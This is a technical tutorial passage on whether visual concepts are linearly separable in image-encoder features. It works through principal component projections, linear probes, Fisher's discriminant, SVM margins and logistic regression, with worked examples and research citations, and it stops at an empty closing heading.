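# Are visual concepts linearly separable? Principal component projections, linear probes and their limits

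## Image features, concepts and separating planes

An image encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Programs that classify, search or caption pictures mostly work from these vectors rather than from the pixels. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers use simple geometric tests to find out whether a property, such as stripes or an object in the left half of the image, can be read from them. In one test, they project the vectors of many images onto a few principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and inspect the plot. In another, they fit a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between images with the property and images without it. The property is linearly separable in that set of images if some flat boundary puts every image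 on the correct side.

### From pixels to a feature vector

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Moving a dog a few pixels to the right changes thousands of them, although the picture still shows the same dog. An encoder transforms this list in stages called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, using weights set during training. The numbers from any layer can serve as a feature vector. Researchers keep the weights fixed during a test, and an encoder with fixed weights is called "frozen".

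Older encoders are mostly convolutional networks, which apply small filters at every position of the image. ResNet-50, a standard example, ends in a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over the grid gives one vector of 2,048 numbers.

Most current encoders are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels a side, so a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed width, then adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to that place in the grid. Without position embeddings, the later steps would treat the patches as an unordered collection. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional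 layout when training starts, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

One further vector joins the 196. This is the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and has the same starting value for every image. All 197 vectors then pass through the layers, and each layer performs two steps:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))
new z = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Here z stands for the whole set of vectors, and norm rescales each of them. Attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, and the MLP, a small two-layer network, transforms each vector separately. Through attention, the class token gathers information from the whole image, and its final value commonly serves as the image's feature vector. Each patch vector still corresponds to one position in the grid, though by the later layers it also contains information from elsewhere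 in the image. Patch vectors are the natural choice for questions about a region. For example, *DINOv3* (2025) fits linear probes to last-layer patch vectors to predict object outlines and depth.

The models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues come in three sizes, with 12, 24 and 32 layers and vectors of 768, 1,024 and 1,280 numbers respectively. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) lists the largest DINOv3 model as having 40 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

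Studies read the vector from different places, even in the same encoder. SigLIP 2 has no class token, so *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* averages its patch vectors instead. DINOv3 adds register tokens, which belong to no patch. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes them as a store for image-level statistics. With CLIP, *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) takes the vector after a final projection into a space shared with text, while the word-meaning study takes it before that projection. *DiRGeo* (2026) reads three encoders at several depths, which gives ten representations. A concept may be separable in one of these and not in another, so the claim "CLIP separates stripes" is incomplete without the layer and the vector.

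### Four ways of training an encoder

Supervised training uses labelled images and penalises the network for predicting the wrong category. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformers this way, on datasets of 1.3 million to 303 million images.

CLIP is trained on captions instead of category labels. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. In a batch of N pairs, this image-text contrastive training raises the similarity between the vectors of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones.

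DINO uses no labels or text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) gave different random crops of the same image to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trained the student to match the teacher's output. The method is called self-distillation because the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a masked reconstruction method in which the encoder receives only about a quarter of an image's patches. A second network, the decoder, is trained to fill in the missing pixels from the encoder's output. After training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

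None of these objectives contains a term for "left half" or "striped", so if such a concept can be separated by a flat boundary, that is a by-product of training for something else.

### Concepts as sets of examples

Researchers usually define a concept by collecting positive examples, which have the property, and negative examples, which lack it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) suggests defining "curly" with a set of hairstyle and texture images, and some of its experiments use as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. The concept need not be one of the network's output categories. A property with several values, such as colour, becomes one yes-or-no concept per value.

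The boundary a classifier learns for a concept depends on the negative examples as much as the positive ones. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates "stripes" with zebras as positives and cows as negatives. A boundary between those two sets might follow the stripes, but it might equally follow the shape of the animal or the grass behind it. The classifier faces a different problem if the negatives are random photographs, and another if they are dotted or meshed textures.

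### Separating planes and convex hulls

Let x be a feature vector with d numbers. A linear rule consists of a weight vector w, also with d numbers, and a single number b, and it computes the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Two sets are strictly linearly separable if some choice of w and b gives a score above zero for every positive and below zero for every negative. The points with a score of zero form the boundary, which is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3 and a hyperplane in general. Here, "plane" refers to all of these. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and changing b shifts the boundary without turning it.

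An equivalent test makes no mention of w and b. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. In two dimensions it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Two finite sets are strictly linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet, a standard fact that Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) use in a study of how projections destroy separability. (If the hulls touch without overlapping in their interiors, a plane can still divide the sets, but some points will lie on it.)

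If a plane separates the positives from the negatives, their convex hulls cannot share a point. The score of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores, so everything in the positives' hull scores above zero and everything in the negatives' hull scores below zero. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, the plane that bisects the shortest segment between them at right angles separates the sets.

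Suppose an encoder produced just two numbers for each image: x₁ is 1 if the object is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, and x₂ is 1 if the object is dark and 0 if it is light. The four kinds of image then sit at the corners of a square in the plane. The line x₂ = ½ separates "dark" from "light", and the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 separates "left and dark" from everything else.

Now take the concept "left or dark, but not both". Its positives are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its negatives are (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is the XOR arrangement, short for "exclusive or". A separating line would need

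w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the positives,
b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the negatives.

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. The convex hulls of the two classes are the diagonals of the square, which cross at its centre. Of the 16 ways to label the four corners, only XOR and its reverse have no separating line.

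The XOR square is also close to the general case. Kirchberger's theorem, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues restate and prove, says that if the convex hulls of two classes meet in d dimensions, then some d + 2 of the points already have class hulls that meet. So in a plane, four points are always enough to show that no line separates the classes. Typically, two segments cross, or a triangle of one class encloses a point of the other. With 768 numbers per vector, the smallest such group may contain 770 images, which is too many to identify by eye.

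Whether a concept is linearly separable depends on both the concept and the representation. If we add a third coordinate, x₃ = x₁x₂, to the XOR example, the plane x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ = ½ separates the two sets. The third coordinate adds no information, since it can be computed from the first two. A layer that computes such products can therefore make a concept linearly separable even if it was not separable in the previous layer.

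### Separable and decodable

Separability is a property of a given, finite set of points, so it doesn't imply that the same plane will classify new images correctly. In d dimensions, d + 1 points in general position are separable under every possible labelling. If each image is a vector of 768 numbers, a researcher could label 769 images by coin toss and would normally still find a plane that separates them perfectly, but that plane would classify new images correctly only about half the time.

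A concept is linearly decodable if a linear rule predicts it well on examples that played no part in the fitting. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give a precise form. Fix the model, the layer, the concept and a distribution of images. The concept counts as linearly represented there if some W and b keep the expected loss at or below a chosen tolerance ε:

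expected loss(Wx + b, true label) ≤ ε.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a tolerance of 0.05 means at least 95% accuracy on images from that distribution. A result for one distribution, such as studio photographs, may not hold for another, such as sketches.

The coin-toss labels were separable but not decodable, and the reverse is common. If a rule classifies 97% of new images correctly, the concept is decodable, but a single mislabelled or unusual photograph inside the other class's convex hull rules out strict separation. Published claims that a concept "is linearly separable" in some encoder usually rest on held-out accuracy, which makes them claims about decodability.

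### Where the practice came from

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, combined projection with a linear model before either was routine for deep networks. At each layer they applied kernel PCA, a variant of principal component analysis that can follow curved structure, kept the d leading components and measured the error of a linear model fitted to those components alone. Their datasets were small by present standards, with 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 greyscale photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. From layer to layer, the category information became concentrated in fewer leading components, and the error for a given d fell. Because kernel PCA transforms the features nonlinearly, a boundary that is flat in the space of components can be curved in the layer's original feature space.

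In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, without a kernel, to the features h of each layer and called it a probe. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where softmax converts scores into probabilities. The probes did not affect the network. In a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last. It fell at every block but one, where it rose from 0.76 to 0.77.

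Some of that fall in error may come from the longer feature vectors in later blocks, which give a linear classifier more inputs. Alain and Bengio averaged each layer's features over the image grid, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 over six blocks with 1,024 numbers each, so vector length cannot explain the whole fall.

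In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. A good score therefore does not by itself show that the network learned anything about the concept, so careful studies also probe an untrained copy of the network as a baseline.

A linear probe measures whether information is in a form that a weighted sum can use, so later layers can do better even though a layer can only keep or lose information about the image. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of a file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion quickly. In a later example, when He and colleagues deepened the decoder of a masked autoencoder from one block to eight, the accuracy of a linear probe on the encoder rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while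 accuracy after retraining the whole encoder rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%.

Probes do not always improve steadily with depth. Lee and colleagues report that in language models, probes for many concepts do best at middle layers. The probing procedure has changed less. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) still saves the frozen features to disk and then fits a logistic regression, much like Alain and Bengio, who found that reading stored features was about 60 times faster than running the network again.

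Kim and colleagues used a linear probe's weights to represent a concept as a direction in the feature space. They trained a linear classifier to tell a concept's examples from random images at a chosen layer, and defined the concept activation vector as the normal to the resulting boundary, which is the vector w. They then measured how a network's score for "zebra" responds to a small step along the w for "striped", and reported the share of zebra images for which the score goes up. This w need not be parallel to the average difference between striped and unstriped images, because it also depends on how the examples spread around their averages.

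Kim and colleagues saw that the method produces a vector even for a randomly chosen set of images. They therefore repeated the fit, typically 500 times with different random negative examples, and kept a concept only if its effect on the category was consistent across runs. Crabbé and van der Schaar later objected to the flat boundary and replaced it with a curved one.

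## What a principal component projection keeps and loses

Kim and colleagues needed labelled examples to find a direction for "striped". Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without labels, from the spread of the feature vectors. Researchers often illustrate an encoder's features with a plot of the first two components or a colour picture made from the first three. A concept can stand out in such a picture, but it can also be missing even when a plane in the full feature space separates it perfectly.

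### Computing the components

Suppose n images give the feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each with d numbers. Principal component analysis first subtracts their average m from every vector, which centres the cloud of points at the origin. Without this centring, the first direction might point from the origin towards the cloud and reveal little about how the images differ.

The next step is the covariance matrix, which has d rows and d columns:

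C = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ.

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C are the variances of the individual numbers, and every other entry measures how two of the numbers vary together. For any vector v of length 1, the variance along v is vᵀCv.

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. There are d such directions at right angles to one another, numbered v₁, …, v_d from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. No direction has more variance than v₁. If a vector of length 1 has coordinates c₁, …, c_d along the components, the squares of those coordinates sum to 1. The variance along the vector is λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d², a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λ₁. The same argument shows that v₂ has the most variance of any direction perpendicular to v₁, and so on.

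Projecting an image onto component k means computing one number, yₖ = vₖ·(x − m). A two-component plot places each image at (y₁, y₂). The explained variance of component k is its share of the total variance, λₖ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

For example, if each vector had two numbers and C had the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the components would be the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with variances 9 and 1. The first component alone would keep 90% of the variance.

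The sign of a component is arbitrary, because −v is an eigenvector whenever v is, so the same data can produce a plot or its mirror image. The components also depend on the scale of each coordinate, since multiplying one coordinate by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and may make it dominate the first component. A set of n images gives at most n − 1 components with any variance, however long the vectors are, so 30 images give at most 29.

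### Whitening and held-out images

Whitening divides each projected number by its standard deviation, zₖ = yₖ/√λₖ. Every direction then has variance 1 and remains uncorrelated with the others. In the two-number example, the first coordinate shrinks by a factor of three and the second stays the same, so the long, thin cloud becomes round.

Whitening that keeps every component with any variance is a reversible linear step for the images in the set, so it cannot change whether a plane separates them. It can change which plane a classifier picks, because it changes the distances between points. It can also magnify directions that contain only noise, as well as those that contain a concept.

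The average, the components and their variances are estimates from a particular set of images. When PCA comes before a classifier, researchers should compute them from the training images alone and apply the same values to the test images. Otherwise the test images influence the classifier's input coordinates.

With 20 training and 20 test images, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, PCA on all 40 gives up to 39 components, enough to reproduce every test vector exactly. PCA on the 20 training images alone gives at most 19 components and loses whatever part of a test vector lies outside their span. A new image would suffer the same loss, so only the second procedure gives a fair estimate of performance on new images. Fitting the components to the whole set is fine if the aim is only to describe a fixed set of images in a plot.

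### What a plot can prove

If a plane (or, in a two-component plot, a line) separates the projected points, then a plane also separates the original vectors. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the k chosen components, so that y = Vᵀ(x − m), and suppose that the score u·y + c is above zero for every positive and below zero for every negative. Then

u·y + c = u·Vᵀ(x − m) + c = (Vu)·x + (c − (Vu)·m).

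The rule with w = Vu and b = c − (Vu)·m gives each original vector the same score as its projection, so it separates the originals.

Two classes that are linearly separable in the full space may not be separable after projection. For example, the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are separable, but dropping the second coordinate maps both to 0. A projection can make the convex hulls of two classes overlap, but it cannot separate hulls that already overlap.

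A clean split in a plot is therefore evidence of separability. It is also less likely to be a coincidence than a split in the full space, where a plane can fit even random labels when there are few images. In a two-dimensional plot, straight lines can produce at most 9,902 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label 100 points. With only ten points, they can produce at most 92 of 1,024, or about 9%, so a researcher who tries a dozen plots of ten images may well find a clean split by luck. A split that isn't due to chance may still follow something other than the concept, as with the zebras and cows.

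When classes are mixed in a plot of two principal components, no line separates them in those two coordinates. The plot omits the other d − 2 coordinates, so the mixing is not evidence against separability in the full space.

### A separable concept that leaves no trace

Suppose an encoder gives three independent numbers per image. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 50. The third, x₃, is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for images without it, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance is about 1. The plane x₃ = 0 separates the two classes perfectly.

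Because the numbers are independent, the principal components are the three axes. A plot of the first two keeps 150/151 of the variance, or 99.3%. But images with and without the concept are distributed identically in the plot, so guessing an image's class from its position there would be right half the time.

In a real sample the components would tilt slightly, because independent numbers are never exactly uncorrelated in a finite set. With 1,000 images the tilt is typically a few thousandths of a radian, so the concept shifts a point by a few thousandths of a unit in a cloud tens of units wide.

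The loss also affects any classifier fitted after the projection. Researchers often keep just enough components to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 95% or 99%. Here both thresholds discard the third component. A probe on what remains can do no better than chance, while a probe on all three numbers makes no errors.

Multiplying the third number by 20 would raise its variance to about 400 and make it the first component. The plot would then show two clearly separate groups, although the images, the concept and the information in the vectors would be unchanged. A PCA plot depends on how large a difference a concept makes compared with everything else that varies in the set.

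Whitening the two retained components doesn't recover the concept. Whitening all three would give the third the same spread as the others, and a plot of components one and three would show two bands. That plot is easy to find with three components, but a vector of 768 numbers allows 294,528 two-component plots, and without labels nothing indicates which one shows the concept.

### Directions chosen with labels

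Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, points out that PCA and a linear classifier both compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers but choose the weights differently. PCA chooses them to maximise the spread of the projected points. For classification, Birchfield uses the direction from one class's average to the other's and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. This rule makes no errors on two well-separated synthetic classes.

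The difference between the averages is a poor guide if the points within each class spread widely in that direction. Fisher's discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, takes this into account. Let m₊ and m₋ be the two class averages, and let S be the covariance within the classes, with each image measured from the average of its own class. Fisher's method finds the w that maximises

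J(w) = (w·(m₊ − m₋))² / (wᵀSw),

the squared gap between the projected averages divided by the variance within the classes. The solution is w = S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), or any multiple of it.

Let S have the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and let two classes of equal size have averages that differ by (2, 0). J is 4/5 = 0.8 along the line between the averages and 20/9, or about 2.2, along Fisher's direction, (5, −4). J is only about 0.25 along the first principal component of the pooled data, which runs roughly along the cloud's long diagonal. In the example with three features, Fisher's direction is the third axis, where J is 4/0.01 = 400. J is zero along both plotted components.

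Using labels brings a risk of overfitting to them, which PCA avoids. S has no inverse unless there are at least d + 2 images, or 770 images for vectors of 768 numbers. With fewer, there is usually a direction along which the classes have different averages and no internal variance, even if the labels are random. Researchers address this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of S or by running PCA first, although PCA can discard the direction they are looking for. Either way, they need held-out images to check the result.

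### Easy and hard features in trained networks

The variances in the three-feature example are invented. To find out what training actually produces, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built tasks in which they knew every feature a network had to compute. Their first networks had four hidden layers and took lists of zeros and ones as input. Each network reported two features through separate outputs:

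easy = A
hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of one input. In the main runs, several inputs carried copies of this value, but a single copy gave similar results. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, which extends the XOR problem from two inputs to four. The remaining inputs are random and irrelevant.

The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much more slowly, but eventually computed both perfectly on held-out lists. Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer, a vector of 64 numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of those numbers, so perfect accuracy means that one plane separates the held-out lists by the easy feature and another separates them by the hard one.

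A plot of the first two components nevertheless showed two clusters separated by the easy feature alone, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each. To measure the imbalance, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) predicted each feature vector from the value of one feature and calculated the share of the total variance the prediction explained. In *Representation biases*, they report over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

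The researchers also deleted components and passed what was left to the network's own output layer. With only two components kept, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Deleting the leading components instead reduced accuracy on the easy feature first.

Adding more easy features made the hard one even less visible. The hard feature appeared along the third component in networks that learned one easy feature, the fourth with two, the fifth with three and the sixth with four. A t-SNE plot, which places points by their nearest neighbours instead of by variance, showed the hard feature more clearly when there were fewer easy features, but it too became difficult to read with four. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a model with hundreds or thousands of features, easier features would hide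 some of the complex but important ones in any typical plot.

A direction that accounts for little of the variance can still matter to the network. By adding or subtracting the average difference between lists with and without the hard feature, the researchers could flip the network's output for that feature on every list without changing its output for the easy feature. This took a smaller shift than flipping the output for the easy feature.

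### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The easy feature may dominate because the networks learn it first. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training some networks on the hard feature alone until they mastered it, then adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and still dominated at the end, so learning order explains only part of the difference.

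Another part of the gap arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in more than one way. XOR can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two methods use different intermediate results. These intermediate results may therefore account for considerable variance in a network, while the hard feature itself accounts for little. To include them, the researchers measured the variance that all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs accounted for together. By this measure, the gap remained large when the networks had learned both features at once. It vanished when they had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs accounted for slightly more variance.

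The two explanations together account well for these small networks, but simple features don't always dominate. Frequency also matters, since features present in only 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Deeper networks had larger gaps. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, some common optimisers slightly favoured the hard feature.

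Whitening ignores variance and treats all components alike. Lampinen and colleagues argue in the 2025 article that this would introduce a new bias, because many directions contain only noise. In their network with two outputs, for example, all but two of the 64 dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its answers.

A feature's variance also influences classifiers later fit to the vectors. In another experiment in the 2024 paper, new classifiers had to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A classifier may therefore make little use of a low-variance concept that is decodable on its own if a more prominent feature predicts the same label.

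### Colour, texture and shape

In their image experiments, Lampinen and colleagues drew objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, combined independently. They trained two kinds of network on 8,192 of these images to predict all three properties: a plain convolutional network and a ResNet-18, whose residual connections let information skip layers. They trained each kind 32 times. Both learned colour fastest and shape slowest.

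In the plain network, colour accounted for the most variance at the final pooling layer, where the network combines information from across the image. Colour's lead was smaller one layer later, just before the output. In ResNet-18, shape accounted for much more variance than colour at both layers. Colour led early in training, but shape soon overtook it. Learning speed therefore does not predict which property will dominate a plot, even when the images and the task are the same.

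The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour properties that require information from a large area, such as shape. Their evidence is mixed, since adding residual connections to the networks that processed lists of zeros and ones did not change their bias.

In another task, each image contained three objects, and the training set grew to 32,768 images. The networks had to classify one object and report whether the other two matched in colour, texture and shape. At the pooling layer of both kinds of network, the basic properties accounted for more variance than the relations "same" and "different". Colour and texture now accounted for more variance than shape in ResNet-18 as well. To find the cause of this reversal, the researchers returned to single objects and replaced the ten-way labels with two-way ones, which reduced shape's lead. When they then added two irrelevant objects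 to the image, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape.

A property may therefore explain more of the variance than other properties in one set of images and less in another, even with the same type of network. These results come from small networks trained with labels on artificial pictures, and they measure shares of variance rather than examine component plots. Still, they give a reason not to conclude that another encoder has lost shape information just because shape is missing from its PCA plot.

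### Coloured maps of DINO patches

In the best-known PCA pictures of image encoders, each point is the vector of one image patch, and the concept in question is often whether the patch belongs to the object. *SINDER* (2024) describes computing the three leading principal components of one image's patch vectors, rescaling the values of each component to the range from 0 to 255, and using them as amounts of red, green and blue. Arranged in their original grid, the patches form a small colour picture in which similar vectors have similar colours.

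The colours in the picture have no fixed meaning. Each of the three components has an arbitrary sign, which allows eight versions of the picture, and the components can be assigned to the colour channels in six ways, which makes 48 versions in all. For its comparison of encoders, *DINOv3* tried all the combinations and printed the most visually compelling one. The choice affects how striking the picture looks, but not the distances between patches in colour space.

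*DINOv2* (2023), which presents a successor to DINO that also trains without labels, uses the first component to find the main object. The researchers ran PCA on the patch vectors and kept the patches with a positive value on the first component. In their examples, these patches covered the object and the rest were background. The researchers then ran PCA again on the object patches of three images from the same category and coloured each patch by its values on the new components. Corresponding parts had matching colours despite changes in pose and style, although nobody had trained the model to recognise parts.

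The threshold on the first component is a linear rule with weight vector w = v₁. Where it correctly separates object from background, it shows, without using labels, that the two are linearly separable in those patches. *DINOv2* supports this claim with pictures, which establish it for the images shown but give no error rate for others.

PCA also doesn't detect whether an image contains an object. Even a photograph of a bare wall has a first component, and thresholding it will divide the wall in two. When there is an object, the component doesn't show which side of the threshold is the foreground, because its sign is arbitrary. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) keeps the side that matches the attention map from the encoder's last layer.

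The threshold is another choice. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) sets it at the median of the first component over the patches of several images, so about half of all patches fall on each side, regardless of how large the objects are. In that paper, a second PCA on the foreground patches gave more consistent masks that did not cut across objects.

Three components can make a good picture because, as *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports, a few components hold most of the variance in DINO features, followed by a long tail. The leading directions also change with the choice of patches. When the researchers cropped one image around an eye, the dominant channel of the features changed from number 755 to number 616, and a crop around a finger made it number 219. A detail missing from the map of a whole image may therefore appear in the map of a crop.

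### Image position in the leading components

Neighbouring patches in these maps usually have similar colours. This could come from the position embeddings, the vectors that give a transformer each patch's location. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, using a DINOv2 model with vectors of 768 numbers. At each layer they fitted a linear classifier to predict a patch's place in the 16 × 16 grid, and took its weights as the directions that encode position.

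The exact position of a patch was linearly decodable up to layer 8, after which accuracy fell sharply. Meanwhile, the space spanned by the position directions shrank from many dimensions to roughly two by the last layers. The researchers liken this to a change from a separate code for each position to a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

In single images, position appeared mainly in about the third to fifth components, so it was not the dominant source of variation. Fel and colleagues then projected the position directions out of the vectors and recomputed the maps. The colours still changed smoothly and followed the outlines of objects. They attribute the smoothness to patch vectors being mixtures of a few prototypes, but it may also arise partly because adjacent patches often show the same surface. The test makes it unlikely that position alone produces the maps, although the researchers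 judged the remaining smoothness by eye and removed only the position information that a linear classifier could find.

Position can still affect later uses of the vectors. *DINO-KNN* (2026) outlines objects by matching patches between images, but some DINOv3 patches match because they lie in similar places, even though their content differs. To correct for this, the method feeds the encoder an image of random noise and estimates the position directions from the leading singular vectors of the resulting patch features, a calculation much like PCA but without the centring. It then removes those directions from every image's features. No patch in a noise image shows an object, so position can dominate the leading directions, whereas in Fel and colleagues' photographs it ranked below the content of the scene.

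## How a linear classifier tests a concept

*DINOv2* thresholds the first principal component, which gives a linear rule without labels. A linear classifier learns its rule from labels and can use all d numbers of the feature vector, including directions with too little variance to show up in a plot. If one plane separates a set of images, infinitely many do, because a slight enough shift or tilt keeps every image on its original side. Linear classifiers differ in which of these planes they select and in what they do when no plane separates the images.

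### The widest margin

Each positive image has the label yᵢ = +1, and each negative image has yᵢ = −1. A plane separates the two sets if yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is above zero for every image. The distance from image i to the plane is |w·xᵢ + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) selects the plane whose nearest images are as far away as possible. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the plane, so we can choose the scale at which the nearest images score exactly +1 or −1. Their distance from the plane is then 1/‖w‖, and the empty band between the classes, called the margin, is 2/‖w‖ wide. The widest margin therefore belongs to the shortest w:

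minimise ½ w·w
subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin problem. It has one solution if the classes are separable and none otherwise. The solution is the plane that bisects the shortest segment between the two convex hulls. It depends only on the support vectors, which are the images at the edge of the margin.

*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) gives a reason to prefer this plane to other separating planes. Its expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. If 1,000 training images produced an average of 30 support vectors, the bound would be 3%. The number of feature dimensions does not appear in the bound, so having many dimensions does not by itself prevent a plane from classifying new images accurately.

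### Slack and the penalty C

A single mislabelled photograph can leave the hard-margin problem without a solution. Cortes and Vapnik therefore gave each image a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short of the required score:

minimise ½ w·w + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

An image outside the margin on its own side needs no slack. Slack between 0 and 1 means the image is inside the margin but on the correct side, and slack above 1 means it is on the wrong side. The constant C sets how much weight is given to reducing slack relative to widening the margin. The total slack is a substitute for the number of errors, which is much harder to minimise. Cortes and Vapnik note that finding the plane with the fewest errors is in general NP-complete.

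Because C sets a finite penalty for errors, an SVM can misclassify an image even when some plane would classify them all correctly. Suppose each image gives a single number. A hundred negatives lie at −1, a hundred positives at +1, and one stray positive at −0.98. A threshold at −0.99 separates the classes, with a margin only 0.02 wide. With C = 1, the SVM puts the threshold at 0 and misclassifies the stray image. The objective it minimizes is then ½ + 1.98 = 2.48, whereas the threshold at −0.99 needs w = 100 and gives an objective of 5,000. The SVM classifies the stray image correctly once C passes 2,500, and it gives the hard-margin answer from C = 5,000 upwards.

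For any separable set, the soft-margin plane likewise coincides with the hard-margin one when C is large enough. This is why researchers use an SVM with a very large C to test separability. But the C required depends on the width of the margin, which nobody knows beforehand. *Support Vector Machines*, the SVM guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives a default of 1, which would have failed here. It also warns that larger values can make fitting up to ten times slower. The library's faster program for linear problems, LinearSVC, solves a slightly different problem because it squares the slack and penalises b as well as w.

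If an SVM makes no errors on the images it was fitted to, the two classes are linearly separable on those images, and anyone can confirm this by checking the sign of each score. If errors remain, the classes may overlap, C may be too small, or the program may have stopped before reaching the best plane.

### Logistic regression

Many probing studies use logistic regression, which turns the score s = w·x + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the concept is present. It minimises

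(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2) w·w,

where n is the number of images and λ sets the strength of a penalty on long weight vectors. An image far out on the correct side contributes little to the loss but never exactly nothing, so every image influences the plane. An SVM ignores images beyond the margin.

Without the penalty, logistic regression has no best solution on separable data. Once a plane classifies every image correctly, doubling w and b makes all the probabilities more extreme and lowers the loss each time. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR*, a study of probes for language models, that this leads to very large and unstable weights, and that any λ above zero restores a finite solution. So if an unpenalised logistic regression fails to converge, it may be because the classes are separable.

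### An exact test

The perceptron, an early learning rule by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, corrects w each time it misclassifies an image and stops when it classifies every image correctly. It never stops if no plane separates the classes. If a separating plane exists, the perceptron finds one after a finite number of corrections, but that number grows as the margin narrows. Since the margin is unknown, a million corrections without success do not prove that the classes are inseparable.

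A linear program settles the question. It keeps the constraints of the hard-margin problem and drops the search for the widest margin:

minimise 0
subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

Any w and b that meet the constraints separate the classes. Requiring a score of at least 1, rather than just above zero, does not exclude any separable set, because if the score closest to zero has size m, dividing w and b by m changes its size to 1.

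When the constraints contradict one another, the solver can prove it by finding two sets of non-negative weights, each set summing to one, that make the weighted average of the positives equal the weighted average of the negatives. This shared average lies in both convex hulls, so no plane can separate the classes. Solvers calculate to a finite precision, so they may fail to detect an extremely thin gap.

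### How many labellings a plane can separate

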